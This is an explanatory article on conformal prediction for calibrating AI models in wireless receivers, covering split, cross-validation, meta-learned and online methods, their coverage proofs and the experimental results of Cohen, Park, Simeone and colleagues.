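# Osvaldo Simeone on calibrating AI models for wireless communications with conformal prediction

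## Why does a radio receiver's AI need more than a best guess, and what does conformal prediction add?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out its mathematics in a 2005 book. In a December 2022 preprint, Kfir Cohen, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone of King's College London and Shlomo Shamai of the Technion in Haifa applied it to three tasks a radio receiver can give a neural network. Demodulation means working out which symbol the transmitter sent. Modulation classification means recognising the signalling scheme behind an unknown signal, and channel prediction, in this work, means forecasting how strong the next received signal will be. The four engineers say nobody had used conformal prediction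 to design AI for communication systems before.

The same work also produced a short paper on demodulation alone, *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction*. Cohen, Park and colleagues presented it in June 2023 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference held in Rhodes. Their slides describe AI tools as "capable of producing accurate, but not trustworthy, models". The full paper, *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023), appeared the same year in the first volume of the IEEE journal *Transactions on Machine Learning in Communications and Networking*. Its abstract makes the same claims as the preprint's, but also specifies which version of the method goes with each task and states that the experiments measure both how often the sets contain the truth and how large they are.

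Simeone stayed at King's until 2025. He is now Professor of Information Engineering at Northeastern University London and co-directs its Intelligent Networked Systems Institute, according to his staff profile, *Osvaldo Simeone*. He has continued to work on the subject, and *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) extends it to the reliability of AI across whole wireless networks.

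The abstract of a talk Simeone gave in February 2024, Imperial College London's *Conformal Prediction for Reliable AI-Based Wireless Communications* (2024), argues that before large-scale adoption, AI tools need to offer the verifiable reliability that engineers expect from model-based methods. An engineer who derives a receiver from equations for noise and fading can calculate its error rate, as long as the equations hold. A neural network trained on examples comes with no such calculation. It does produce confidence figures, but these may not be reliable.

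### Accuracy and calibration

In the paper's example, an unlicensed radio link has to pick one of four channels. One model gives the channels probabilities of 90, 2, 5 and 3% of being the best, and another gives 30, 20, 25 and 25%. Both models pick the first channel, so they are equally accurate on this decision. But given the second model's probabilities, a sensible link might hold off transmitting, since a wrong choice could interfere with the licensed users of the band.

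A model's confidence scores are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Out of a hundred decisions made at 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that reports 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is well calibrated but too inaccurate to be much use.

Neural networks that learn from little data tend to be overconfident, and this can easily happen in demodulation. In the set-up of Cohen and colleagues, the transmitter's hardware distorts each symbol in a way that is hard to model, and the channel rotates it by an unknown phase. Both effects change from one frame (a short burst of transmission) to the next, so the receiver learns a new demodulator for every frame from the pilots, which are symbols whose values it already knows. With a few dozen pilots, many different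 decision boundaries fit about equally well. Ordinary training, called frequentist in the paper, produces only one of them. The training loss also keeps falling as the network's probability for each pilot's correct symbol approaches 1, which a flexible network can achieve partly by fitting the noise. The resulting probabilities don't reflect how many other boundaries would have fit about as well.

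Bayesian learning addresses this directly by keeping a distribution over the network's parameters and averaging the predictions of the different settings. Each setting is weighted by a prior belief and by how well it fits the pilots. When plausible settings give different predictions, the average is less confident. This helps, but the averaged probabilities are only right if the prior and the family of models suit the real channel. Engineers also have to approximate the distribution, because in practice nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

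Temperature scaling is a fix that takes less computation. The designer tunes a single number on held-out data and divides the network's raw outputs by it. This softens all the probabilities without changing which answer ranks first. One number cannot fix a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, and that number is estimated from a limited sample.

The assessment of these methods has not changed since 2022. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026), Su, Zhu and colleagues, including Simeone, find that Bayesian methods, ensembles of networks and temperature scaling generally lack a distribution-free guarantee for finite data, one that holds for any number of examples and whatever process generates them.

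### From probabilities to sets

Conformal prediction changes the receiver's output to a prediction set rather than correcting the model's probabilities. A prediction set is a subset of the possible answers, or an interval when the answer is a number. Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, called the miscoverage level, which makes the coverage target 1 − α. A set of every possible answer has perfect coverage but gives the receiver no information, so the paper also measures inefficiency, the average size of the sets.

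Sets are useful because the rest of a system can plan around them. Su and colleagues give the example of a base station that aims its beam using an estimate of the user's position. The station can take a set of plausible positions and choose a beam that serves all of them, instead of relying on a single estimate. The chance of an outage is then the chance that the set does not include the user's true position. A larger set requires a wider beam, which reduces capacity.

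A naive set predictor builds such a set from a model's probabilities by taking the most likely answers, in order, until their total probability reaches 1 − α. At α = 0.1, it would return only the first channel for the model that reported 90%, and all four for the model that reported 30, 20, 25 and 25%. But if answers to which the model gives 90% are right only 70% of the time, the one-answer sets built from them contain the right answer only 70% of the time, even though the target is 90%.

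### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest conformal method tests the model on examples not used in training and uses the results to set the cut-off. The paper calls this method validation-based conformal prediction, though it is more commonly known as split conformal prediction.

1. Divide the labelled examples (the pilots, in demodulation) into a training part and a calibration part of N examples. Train the model on the training part and then leave it alone.
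2. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly its true answer fits the model's output. The paper uses the log-loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the true answer y on seeing the input x. A probability near 1 scores close to 0, and a probability of 1% scores 4.6.
3. Sort the N scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up, or ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉. If k is larger than N, the threshold is infinity.
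4. For a new input, score every candidate answer the same way, and keep those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a transmitter uses four symbols, A to D, and the receiver has 19 calibration pilots. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Let the sorted scores (illustrative ones) be 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.48, 0.60, 0.89, 2.12, 3.22 and 4.61. The threshold is the 18th, 3.22, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. So the receiver keeps any symbol to which the network gives at least 4%. Now a new sample arrives:

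| Candidate | Network's probability | Log-loss | Naive set | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 0.09 | in | in |
| B | 6% | 2.81 | out | in |
| C | 2% | 3.91 | out | out |
| D | 1% | 4.61 | out | out |

The naive rule stops at A because 91% already passes the target. The conformal set also keeps B. It should, because the network gave the true symbol a probability of 12% or less on three of the nineteen pilots, so a 6% from this network is not a good reason to rule a symbol out. For a more ambiguous sample, with probabilities of 40, 35, 20 and 5%, the same threshold keeps all four symbols, meaning that the sample isn't enough to rule any of them out.

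### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, all the symbols in a frame, including the pilots, share the same unknown phase and distortion, so they are not independent. They are still exchangeable because shuffling them within the frame does not change their joint distribution.

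When the N calibration scores and the score of the new input's true answer are all different, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the list sorted from smallest to largest. If it is in one of the first k places, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score and the true answer is in the set. If it is in a later place, at least k calibration scores are below it, and the true answer is left out. Coverage is therefore exactly k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up. In the example, it is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the result with this argument and several others in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

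The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network, so a bad demodulator gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. It does require the clean split between training and calibration pilots in step 1. If the network had trained on the calibration pilots, their scores would be misleadingly low compared with the score of a fresh symbol, and the N + 1 places would no longer be equally likely. The split leaves less data for training, which is a problem when pilots are few. Cross-validation conformal prediction addresses this by training several models so that every pilot can be used for both training and calibration. A channel that drifts over time breaks exchangeability, and online conformal prediction is meant for that case.

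### How much calibration data it takes

The "+1" in the formula sets a minimum number of calibration points. The threshold is finite only if k is at most N, which requires N ≥ 1/α − 1. At α = 0.1, that means at least 9 points, and with exactly 9 the threshold is the largest score. With 8 points, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method returns every possible symbol, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

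The minimum number of calibration points rises about tenfold when the target miss rate is ten times stricter. A miss rate of one in ten thousand, α = 0.0001, requires at least 9,999 calibration points. Cohen and colleagues test frames with at most 48 pilots. If half of those are used for calibration, the strictest miss rate that allows a finite threshold is 1 in 25, or 4%. A demodulator that learns afresh in every frame therefore cannot achieve very high reliability with this method, however good the network is.

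### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% in the example is an average over everything random in the procedure: the training pilots, the calibration pilots, and the new symbol with its noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that this suits demodulation because the receiver builds a new demodulator for each frame, so the coverage probability can be read as the fraction of correct sets over many frames. That seems right, but the average doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for any particular symbol or frame.

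Prediction sets that contain the transmitted symbol for 90% of samples overall may do so for 97% of the clean four-fifths and only 62% of the noisy fifth, where a receiver most needs help. A 90% guarantee for each input separately would be better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, as received radio samples do, no method can provide one for all possible data distributions and still give informative sets.

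Their proof takes any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and compares the real world with a second one. The two are almost identical, but in the second, on very rare occasions, the input is exactly x and the answer is then always y. A method whose 90% guarantee holds in every world must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time in the second world. If the occasions are rare enough, data from the two worlds will nearly always look the same, so the method must include y just as often in the real world. Since y was arbitrary, this holds for every answer. With four possible symbols, the average set would contain at least 3.6 of them, and for a numerical answer such as signal strength, the average interval would be infinitely long.

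A designer can get a coarser guarantee by sorting inputs into a few groups, for instance by signal-to-noise ratio, and computing a separate threshold for each. The coverage then holds within each group, though each needs at least 9 calibration points of its own at α = 0.1.

Once the receiver has its calibration pilots, the threshold is fixed, and so is the true coverage of the sets it will produce, which may be above or below 90%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, state the exact distribution of that coverage, a result they trace to Vovk in 2012. For N independent calibration points with continuous scores, where the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the coverage has a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives this in a few lines. Applying the scores' cumulative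 distribution function to each score gives N independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which has that Beta distribution.

With 19 points and k = 18, this gives Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.90, as the guarantee requires, but a standard deviation of about 0.065. About 42% of calibration sets leave the receiver with true coverage below 90%, and about 8% leave it below 80%. More data narrows the spread. Ramos and colleagues put the chance of falling below 80% at about 4% for 30 points, and with 999 points the standard deviation is under 0.01.

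Measuring coverage on test data adds further noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta. With 19 calibration points and 100 test symbols, the standard deviation is about 0.072, so 82% coverage on a single frame does not indicate a problem.

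A designer who wants most individual frames to reach 90% coverage can aim for an average above 90%, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose the stricter level. But with 19 pilots, even using the largest score as the threshold leaves coverage below 90% for about 13.5% of calibration sets. Getting that share below 5% takes at least 29 pilots for calibration alone.

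## How well does it work for demodulation and modulation classification when data are scarce?

Splitting a few dozen pilots between training and calibration makes the prediction sets larger. If a frame has 36 pilots and half go to calibration, the network trains on only 18 and distinguishes the symbols less well. It assigns lower probabilities to true symbols, which raises the threshold, and higher probabilities to wrong symbols, so more of them enter the sets.

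When the calibration half is small, rounding also makes the prediction sets larger than the target coverage requires. With 18 scores and α = 0.1, 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 rounds up to 18, so the threshold is the largest score and the coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%, instead of 90%. With 16 pilots, each half has only 8, one fewer than the minimum of 9 needed for calibration.

### Cross-validation, step by step

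The K-fold version of cross-validation conformal prediction that Cohen and colleagues use works like this:

1. Divide the N examples into K equal groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on all the other folds. This takes K training runs.
3. Score each example with the one model that did not train on it, which gives N nonconformity scores.
4. For a new input, score each candidate answer with all K models. Compare its score from each model with the scores of the examples in the fold that model left out, and count the examples that score at least as high as the candidate.
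5. Add up the counts over the K folds, and keep the candidate if the total is at least α(N + 1), rounded down.

With 48 pilots and K = 4, each model trains on 36 pilots, compared with 24 under an even split. A symbol is included in the prediction set if its counts across the four folds add up to at least 4, which is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 rounded down. A symbol with counts of 2, 0, 1 and 1 meets this threshold exactly.

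The method requires K training runs instead of one, and K times as many network evaluations for each received sample. When K = N, each model is trained on all but one example, a version statisticians call the jackknife+. It generally gives the smallest prediction sets of the family, but with 48 pilots it requires training 48 networks.

Cross-validation also needs a training procedure that ignores the order of the data. Split conformal prediction works with any training method because the calibration examples do not influence the model. In cross-validation, however, each example helps train the models that score the others. If training gave more weight to the last pilots than to the first, shuffling the pilots would change the scores, so the symmetry that the proof relies on would be lost. Gradient descent on the whole data set at once ignores order. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses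 small batches, is acceptable if it draws them at random, but the guarantee is then also an average over the randomness of the training.

### Demodulation with at most 48 pilots

The transmitter in the demodulation test uses 8-point amplitude-phase-shift keying (APSK), in which each symbol is one of eight combinations of amplitude and phase and carries three bits. It builds the signal from two waves a quarter-cycle apart, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components, so the symbols can be drawn as eight points on a plane with I and Q as axes. I/Q imbalance is a hardware fault in which the two waves have unequal gains and are not exactly a quarter-cycle apart, which stretches and skews the pattern of points. In the simulation, the gain error can reach 15% and the angle error 15 degrees. The channel then rotates the whole pattern by a random phase and adds noise. The signal-to-noise ratio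 is 5 dB, so the signal has only about three times the power of the noise.

The demodulator is a small network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 30 units, but it still has about 1,500 parameters to fit to a few dozen pilots. Standard training takes 120 gradient steps and keeps the final parameters. The Bayesian alternative, Langevin Monte Carlo, adds random noise to each step so that the parameters keep moving among settings that fit the pilots. It discards the first 100 settings and averages the predictions of the next 20.

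Cohen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each number of pilots, each with a new channel and 100 test symbols, at α = 0.1. With few pilots, the naive set predictor fell short of 90% coverage under both standard and Bayesian training, while every conformal method stayed above 90%. The conformal sets were larger than the naive ones but shrank as the number of pilots increased. Four-fold cross-validation gave smaller sets than the split method, and leave-one-out cross-validation gave the smallest. Bayesian training generally made the conformal sets smaller.

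The split method's measured coverage is averaged over 50 frames, so it is uncertain by about one percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%, but not from 89%.

### Modulation classification with 4,800 signals

Before an unlicensed transmitter uses a band, it has to check whether any signal there comes from a licensed user, and the signal's modulation is a useful clue. For modulation classification, Cohen and colleagues used a public data set with 24 analog and digital modulation types, in which each signal is a series of 1,024 complex samples. They kept only signals with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 6 dB, which left about 1.28 million, and gave the classifier 4,800 of them. This is roughly 200 per type, which is few for a ten-layer convolutional network.

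The engineers repeated the experiment 32 times with different data, testing on 1,000 further signals each time. The naive set predictor's average coverage was below 90%, and its coverage varied widely from run to run. The conformal methods all averaged at least 90% coverage, with much less variation. Leave-one-out would have needed 4,800 networks per run, so the engineers used 6 and 12 folds instead. Even six folds gave smaller sets than the split method.

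Rounding has almost no effect here, because 2,400 calibration points give a coverage of 90.004%. The improvement must come mainly from the training data, because each of the six models is trained on 4,000 signals, while the split method's single model is trained on 2,400. But the noisiest signals were dropped, which leaves the easier part of the problem. The result therefore doesn't show how large the prediction sets would get near the noise floor, where a spectrum-sharing radio may well have to work.

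### The proof stops near 80%

The cross-validation methods gave the smaller sets in both tests, but their guarantee is weaker than the split method's 1 − α. Leave-one-out has a proved coverage of 1 − 2α, and for K folds the proved level is

1 − 2α − min{ 2(1 − 1/K)/(N/K + 1), (1 − K/N)/(K + 1) }.

With α = 0.1, N = 4,800 and K = 6, the smaller of the two terms in the brackets is about 0.002, so the guaranteed coverage is 79.8%. The guarantee is weaker for the demodulation test because its folds are tiny.

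| Test and method (α = 0.1) | Training runs | Examples per model | Proved coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pilots, split | 1 | 24 | 90% |
| 48 pilots, K = 4 | 4 | 36 | 68.5% |
| 48 pilots, leave-one-out | 48 | 47 | 80% |
| 4,800 signals, split | 1 | 2,400 | 90% |
| 4,800 signals, K = 6 | 6 | 4,000 | 79.8% |
| 4,800 signals, K = 12 | 12 | 4,400 | 79.5% |

The factor of two comes from comparing scores that different models produced. In the leave-one-out case, we can group the new example and its true answer with the N others, then compare each pair using a model trained on all the rest. One example outscores the other if its nonconformity score under that model is higher. The method misses the true answer only if the new example outscores at least (1 − α)(N + 1) of the others. If a single model had scored everything, the comparisons would follow one ranking, and at most a share α of the examples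 could outscore that many others. With a different model for each pair, the comparisons can be circular, with A outscoring B, B outscoring C and C outscoring A.

Suppose s examples each outscore enough others to count as a miss. There are s(s − 1)/2 comparisons among them, and in each comparison at least one example fails to outscore the other, so they average at least (s − 1)/2 failures each. But an example that counts as a miss can have at most α(N + 1) − 1 failures, so s must be less than 2α(N + 1). By exchangeability, the new example is no more likely than any other to be one of the s, so the chance of a miss is below 2α.

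A designer who needs proven coverage of about 90% can run the method at α/2. With six folds and 4,800 signals, this guarantees 89.8% but produces larger sets. Cohen and colleagues kept α = 0.1 in their experiments, as earlier statistical work recommended. In the conference version, they say numerical evidence suggests that halving is "practically unnecessary". Their own measurements agree, but cover only two data sets. The paper's general claim of coverage at the designer's chosen level applies to the split method as tested, but applies to the more efficient methods only when α is halved.

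In *Improving the Statistical Efficiency of Cross-Conformal Prediction*, Gasparin and Ramdas later proposed variants that produce smaller sets but still guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage.

### A stricter rule that restores 90%

*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) presents a version with the full guarantee, which uses a min-max variant of cross-validation. The preprint came out in October 2022, two months before that of the main wireless paper.

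The variant takes the lowest score that any of the K models gives a candidate answer and compares it with all N calibration scores. This prevents circular comparisons. In the leave-one-out case, one example outscores another only if its lowest score is above the other's score, and therefore above the other's lowest score. Every comparison then follows the ranking by lowest score, so at most a share α of the examples can score high enough to count as a miss. Because each candidate is scored by its most favourable model, wrong answers also enter the prediction set more easily.

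To guarantee a miss rate of α with fewer folds (K) than examples (N), the min-max method has to run at a stricter level, α′ = α − (1 − K/N)/(K + 1), and α′ has to be at least 1/(N + 1). For 4,800 signals and K = 6, the subtracted term is 14.3 percentage points, so the method can't guarantee a 10% miss rate. With K = 12 it can, but it has to run at a miss rate of 2.3%, which makes the sets much larger. Raising that level to 9% takes about a hundred folds. Cohen and colleagues chose few folds to save computing time, and with few folds the full guarantee is either unattainable or requires much larger sets. Nobody has reported how large the min-max sets would be on their 24-way task.

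*Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2024) extends the min-max idea to other kinds of error. Conformal risk control bounds the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of a signal's components that the receiver gets wrong. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise when the set grows. The cross-validation version computes the average loss in each of the K folds, adds a dummy fold with the worst possible loss, and picks the lowest threshold at which the average over all K + 1 folds is at most α.

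For a loss between 0 and 1, the dummy fold contributes 1/(K + 1) even if the real folds have no loss, so α = 0.1 requires K ≥ 9. With nine folds, the dummy alone reaches the 0.1 limit, and the real folds must have zero loss. With 20 folds, they can have an average loss of 5.5%, which permits a lower threshold and smaller sets.

The paper's vector regression test uses simulated data with 50 inputs and 30 outputs. A linear model predicts the outputs, each prediction set consists of 30 intervals, and the loss is the fraction of outputs outside their intervals. Over 50 simulations with 200 test points each, both the split and the cross-validation versions kept the average loss within the target of 0.1. Cross-validation gave narrower intervals, especially with small data sets, and Cohen and colleagues found that 20 folds balanced interval width and computing time well. The test is a useful check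 of the theorem, but it doesn't involve radio signals.

### Learning from other tasks

Cross-validation makes better use of a receiver's nine examples but doesn't add any. Meta-learning brings in data from earlier, related tasks. In demodulation, a task would be a frame with its own channel. In Park and colleagues' classification test, a task is telling two particular modulation types apart.

Their method, meta-XB, learns the starting parameters from which the network trains on each new task. It optimizes them to make the min-max prediction sets as small as possible, on average, over the earlier tasks. Set size is a whole number that changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. During this phase, Park and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation in which an answer can be partly in a set and a weighted average of the scores replaces the exact threshold. On a new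 task, the receiver uses the exact rule.

The coverage guarantee still holds because the starting point is fixed before the new task's data arrive, and training from it still does not depend on their order. The guarantee applies to each task separately, whereas an earlier method, meta-VB, guarantees coverage only on average across tasks. With meta-VB, coverage can therefore be too low for a receiver in a bad channel if it is high enough in other channels to compensate. *Learning to learn how to calibrate* (2022), a blog post by the King's College London group, presents the per-task guarantee as the main difference between the two methods.

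The radio test uses 16 of the 24 modulation types for the earlier tasks and the other 8 for new ones. Each new task has 9 labelled signals and two possible answers, with α = 0.1. The split method and plain cross-validation both returned uninformative sets containing both answers. This was inevitable for the split method, which needs at least nine calibration signals at this α, because any split of nine signals leaves fewer. Meta-VB and meta-XB both gave clearly smaller sets over 100 test tasks, but only meta-XB kept its coverage on the individual tasks. Eight types make only 28 pairs, so the test covers a fairly narrow range of problems.

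A synthetic test with five possible answers shows the size of the gain more clearly. After learning from 100 earlier tasks, meta-XB produced sets with an average of 3 answers, while plain cross-validation's sets had more than 4. Each earlier task supplied 500 examples, so removing one or two answers per set took 50,000 labelled examples from other tasks. Meta-XB kept its advantage on new tasks with up to about 40 examples. With 80 or more, the conventional methods did better, and learning from the earlier tasks may have made meta-XB's results worse.

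Park and colleagues also try adaptive nonconformity scores, which earlier statistical work had proposed to improve coverage on individual inputs. A candidate's adaptive score is its own probability plus that of every other answer that is at least as likely under the model. If a network gives four symbols probabilities of 91, 6, 2 and 1%, their scores are 0.91, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. The log-loss applies the same minimum probability to every input, while the adaptive score adds answers to the set, most likely first, until their total probability is high enough. In the synthetic test, adaptive scores brought coverage closer to the target for individual inputs but made the sets larger on average, and they don't guarantee coverage for each input.

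### Demodulation without retraining

Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, return to demodulation with full conformal prediction, which uses every pilot for both training and calibration. For each candidate symbol, the method labels the new sample with that candidate, adds it to the pilots and trains a fresh model. It keeps the candidate if its score is not unusually high among all the scores from that model. The guarantee is the full 1 − α, but with four possible symbols, each received sample needs four training runs.

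Deng and colleagues avoid these runs with a Transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. It takes the labelled pilots as part of its input and outputs the symbol probabilities directly. They trained it in advance on 256 simulated tasks, with an objective that rewards small prediction sets. They also arranged its connections so that the order of the pilots doesn't affect the output.

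The test used QPSK, a four-symbol modulation, with 19 pilots and signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 10 dB. All the methods had coverage of around 90%. The new method had the smallest prediction sets, averaging 1.216 symbols, about 7% smaller than those from the same approach with ordinary training. The comparison methods that split the pilots, using 10 for training and 9 for calibration, had larger sets.

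Processing one received sample took 2.9 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, compared with about 60 milliseconds for full conformal prediction with retraining. But a link that carries a million symbols per second allows only one microsecond per symbol, so a practical receiver would have to process many samples in parallel or use much faster hardware.

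## Can the guarantee survive a channel that keeps changing?

The methods so far need exchangeable data, and a series of measurements over time is usually not exchangeable. Suppose a receiver records its signal strength while the user walks towards a building. Neighbouring readings are similar and the level slowly falls, so shuffling the readings would destroy the pattern. If the user then steps behind the building, the signal may drop by 20 dB. A threshold set from the earlier readings reflects the model's errors in easier conditions, so the prediction sets may miss the true value far more often than planned.

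Online conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference, makes no assumption about how the data arise. It treats the data as one fixed sequence and adjusts its prediction sets after observing whether each one contained the true answer. It guarantees that the fraction of sets containing the true answer approaches 1 − α as predictions accumulate. This is a long-run hit rate rather than a coverage probability, which would require a probability distribution. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence, even one that an adversary picks to defeat the method, but it does not apply to any particular moment.

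### Rolling conformal inference, step by step

Cohen and colleagues use a version called rolling conformal inference, which comes from Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*. When the answer is a number and α = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Two neural networks take the recent readings and estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles of the next one, the levels it should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. The naive set predictor returns the interval between these estimates.
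2. Widen the interval at each end by φ(θ), where θ is a running correction. For positive θ, φ(θ) = e^θ − 1. For negative θ, φ(θ) = −(e^|θ| − 1), which narrows the interval.
3. When the next reading arrives, set err to 1 if it is outside the interval and to 0 if it is inside.
4. Update the correction: θ ← θ + γ(err − α), where γ is a step size.
5. Train both networks a little further on the new reading, and repeat.

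The networks learn quantiles by training with an asymmetric loss. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 19 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount.

Cohen and colleagues set γ = 0.03. A miss then adds 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 to θ and a hit subtracts 0.003, so nine hits cancel one miss. If more than one reading in ten falls outside its interval, θ rises and the intervals widen, and if fewer do, they narrow.

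### Why the long-run rate comes out right

Over I predictions, the updates to θ add up to

θ[I+1] − θ[1] = γ × (number of misses − αI).

Dividing both sides by γI gives

miss rate − α = (θ[I+1] − θ[1]) / (γI).

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any data and any pair of networks. If θ stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/I, so the miss rate approaches α.

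θ stays within limits if the set contains every possible answer whenever θ is above some value, and is empty whenever θ is below some lower value. Above the upper value a miss is impossible, so θ can only fall, and below the lower value a hit is impossible, so θ can only rise. θ can therefore overshoot either value by at most one step.

Widening an interval by a finite amount never covers every real number, so for signal strength the readings and the quantile estimates must both be bounded. Suppose they stay within a 100 dB range. Widening by 100 dB at each end then always covers the range, and narrowing by more than 50 dB at each end always leaves an empty interval. The exponential φ reaches these amounts at θ ≈ 4.6 and θ ≈ −3.9. With γ = 0.03, the miss rate after I predictions is then guaranteed to be within 286/I of 10%. That is 2.9 percentage points after 10,000 predictions, but 29 points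 after 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. With φ(θ) = θ, the bound would be 50 points even after 10,000 predictions. These are worst cases, and the miss rate on real data usually converges much faster.

### Predicting signal strength

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on two measured series of received signal strength. One comes from an outdoor radio that follows IEEE 802.15.4, a standard for low-power devices, and switches among 16 frequency channels. The other comes from an indoor 5.8 GHz link between two devices with no line of sight. The networks used the 20 most recent samples from each series, along with the channel number for the outdoor radio.

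The naive intervals fell short of 90% coverage on both series. The online method converged to 90%, with intervals about 8% wider. This small increase suggests that the quantile estimates were already fairly good, because poor ones would have needed much more widening to reach the same coverage. The engineers excluded the first 1,000 samples from both measurements as a warm-up, so the results don't cover the period when the guarantee is weakest.

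Predicting signal strength is a narrower task than predicting the full channel, because signal strength is one number at each moment. To aim a beam, a transmitter with many antennas needs the channel's amplitude and phase for each antenna and frequency, which can be hundreds of numbers.

### Reserving slots for urgent traffic

The same kind of update can also control a decision. A base station that serves both broadband users and devices with urgent packets has to reserve time slots for the urgent packets before they arrive, and broadband users can't use those slots. *Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) starts from a predictor that gives a probability to each possible pattern of urgent arrivals in the next frame. A naive scheduler takes the most likely patterns until their total probability reaches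 1 − α and reserves enough slots to serve any one of them.

A frame succeeds only if every urgent packet gets its own slot within the delay limit. With a limit of two slots, packets that arrive in slots 7 and 8 can't both get through if slot 9 is the only reserved slot from 7 to 10.

The online scheduler replaces the fixed α with a running level θ, which it lowers after a failed frame and raises after a successful one. When θ is lower, the scheduler includes more patterns, so the base station reserves more slots. The update has the opposite sign from the one for intervals because a larger θ here means less protection.

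Each simulated frame had 12 slots and up to six urgent packets. The delay limit was one slot and the reliability target was 90%. Between frames, the number of packets rose by one with probability 16% and fell by one with the same probability, within its limits. One predictor used 2% for both probabilities and so underestimated the traffic. With it, the naive scheduler succeeded in only 82% of frames, while the online scheduler met the target. The other predictor used 40% and overestimated the traffic. The naive scheduler then succeeded in 98% of frames but left only 45% of slots for broadband. The online scheduler lowered reliability to 90% and raised the broadband share to 66%.

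A second test set the target at 99% and varied both the true and the assumed probabilities, with 4,000 frames for each combination. The naive scheduler fell below the target or overshot it, depending on the mismatch, while the online scheduler stayed close to it. However, all the traffic was synthetic, and the predictors used the right model with the wrong parameter values, which is a mild error.

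Urgent services may also need much stricter targets. In their 2025 review, Simeone and colleagues give the example of an operator that wants latency below one millisecond for 99.99% of users. At that level, the scheduler would need 9,999 successful frames to offset one failure, so it would be very slow to release slots it didn't need.

### Misses that come in runs

A 90% hit rate over 10,000 predictions allows 1,000 misses in a row. The feedback works against such runs, but it can be slow. With the signal-strength settings and θ starting at 0, it takes 89 consecutive misses to widen the interval by 10 dB at each end, unless the networks adapt first.

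The scheduler has a worse version of this problem. A frame with no urgent packets always counts as a success, and the published update puts no upper limit on θ. After 1,000 such frames at the 90% target, θ has risen by 10, even though the scheduler stops reserving slots once θ reaches 1. When urgent traffic returns, about 100 frames have to fail before the base station reserves any slots again. Overall reliability would still be above 90%. Capping θ at 1 would fix this and still keep long-run reliability at or above the target.

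Feldman and colleagues measured how much misses cluster on five real data series, including wind power, road traffic and electricity prices. At each time step, they counted the consecutive misses up to that point, then averaged the counts over time. If misses were independent with probability α, the average would be α/(1 − α), or 1/9 at α = 0.1. Rolling conformal inference met its coverage target, but its average count was above 1/9, so its misses tended to cluster.

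They fix this by replacing err in the update with the count itself and setting the target to 1/9. The third miss in a row then raises θ about three times as much as the first. This brought the average count down to 1/9 and kept coverage valid. Since the count is at least 1 at every miss, an average of 1/9 also limits the miss rate to 11.1%. None of the five series came from a radio, but the change needs no extra data and would be easy to try on radio data.

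### Valid but uninformative sets

A method that returned the whole range nine times out of ten and an empty set the other time would have exactly 90% coverage but be useless. More realistically, one shared threshold can meet the average target but cover hard inputs too rarely, as with split conformal prediction.

*Localized Adaptive Risk Control* (Zecchin and Simeone, 2024) makes the threshold the sum of a shared constant and a function of the input. When the loss exceeds its target, the update raises the threshold most for inputs similar to the latest one, and older corrections gradually fade. As in conformal risk control, the loss can be something other than a miss.

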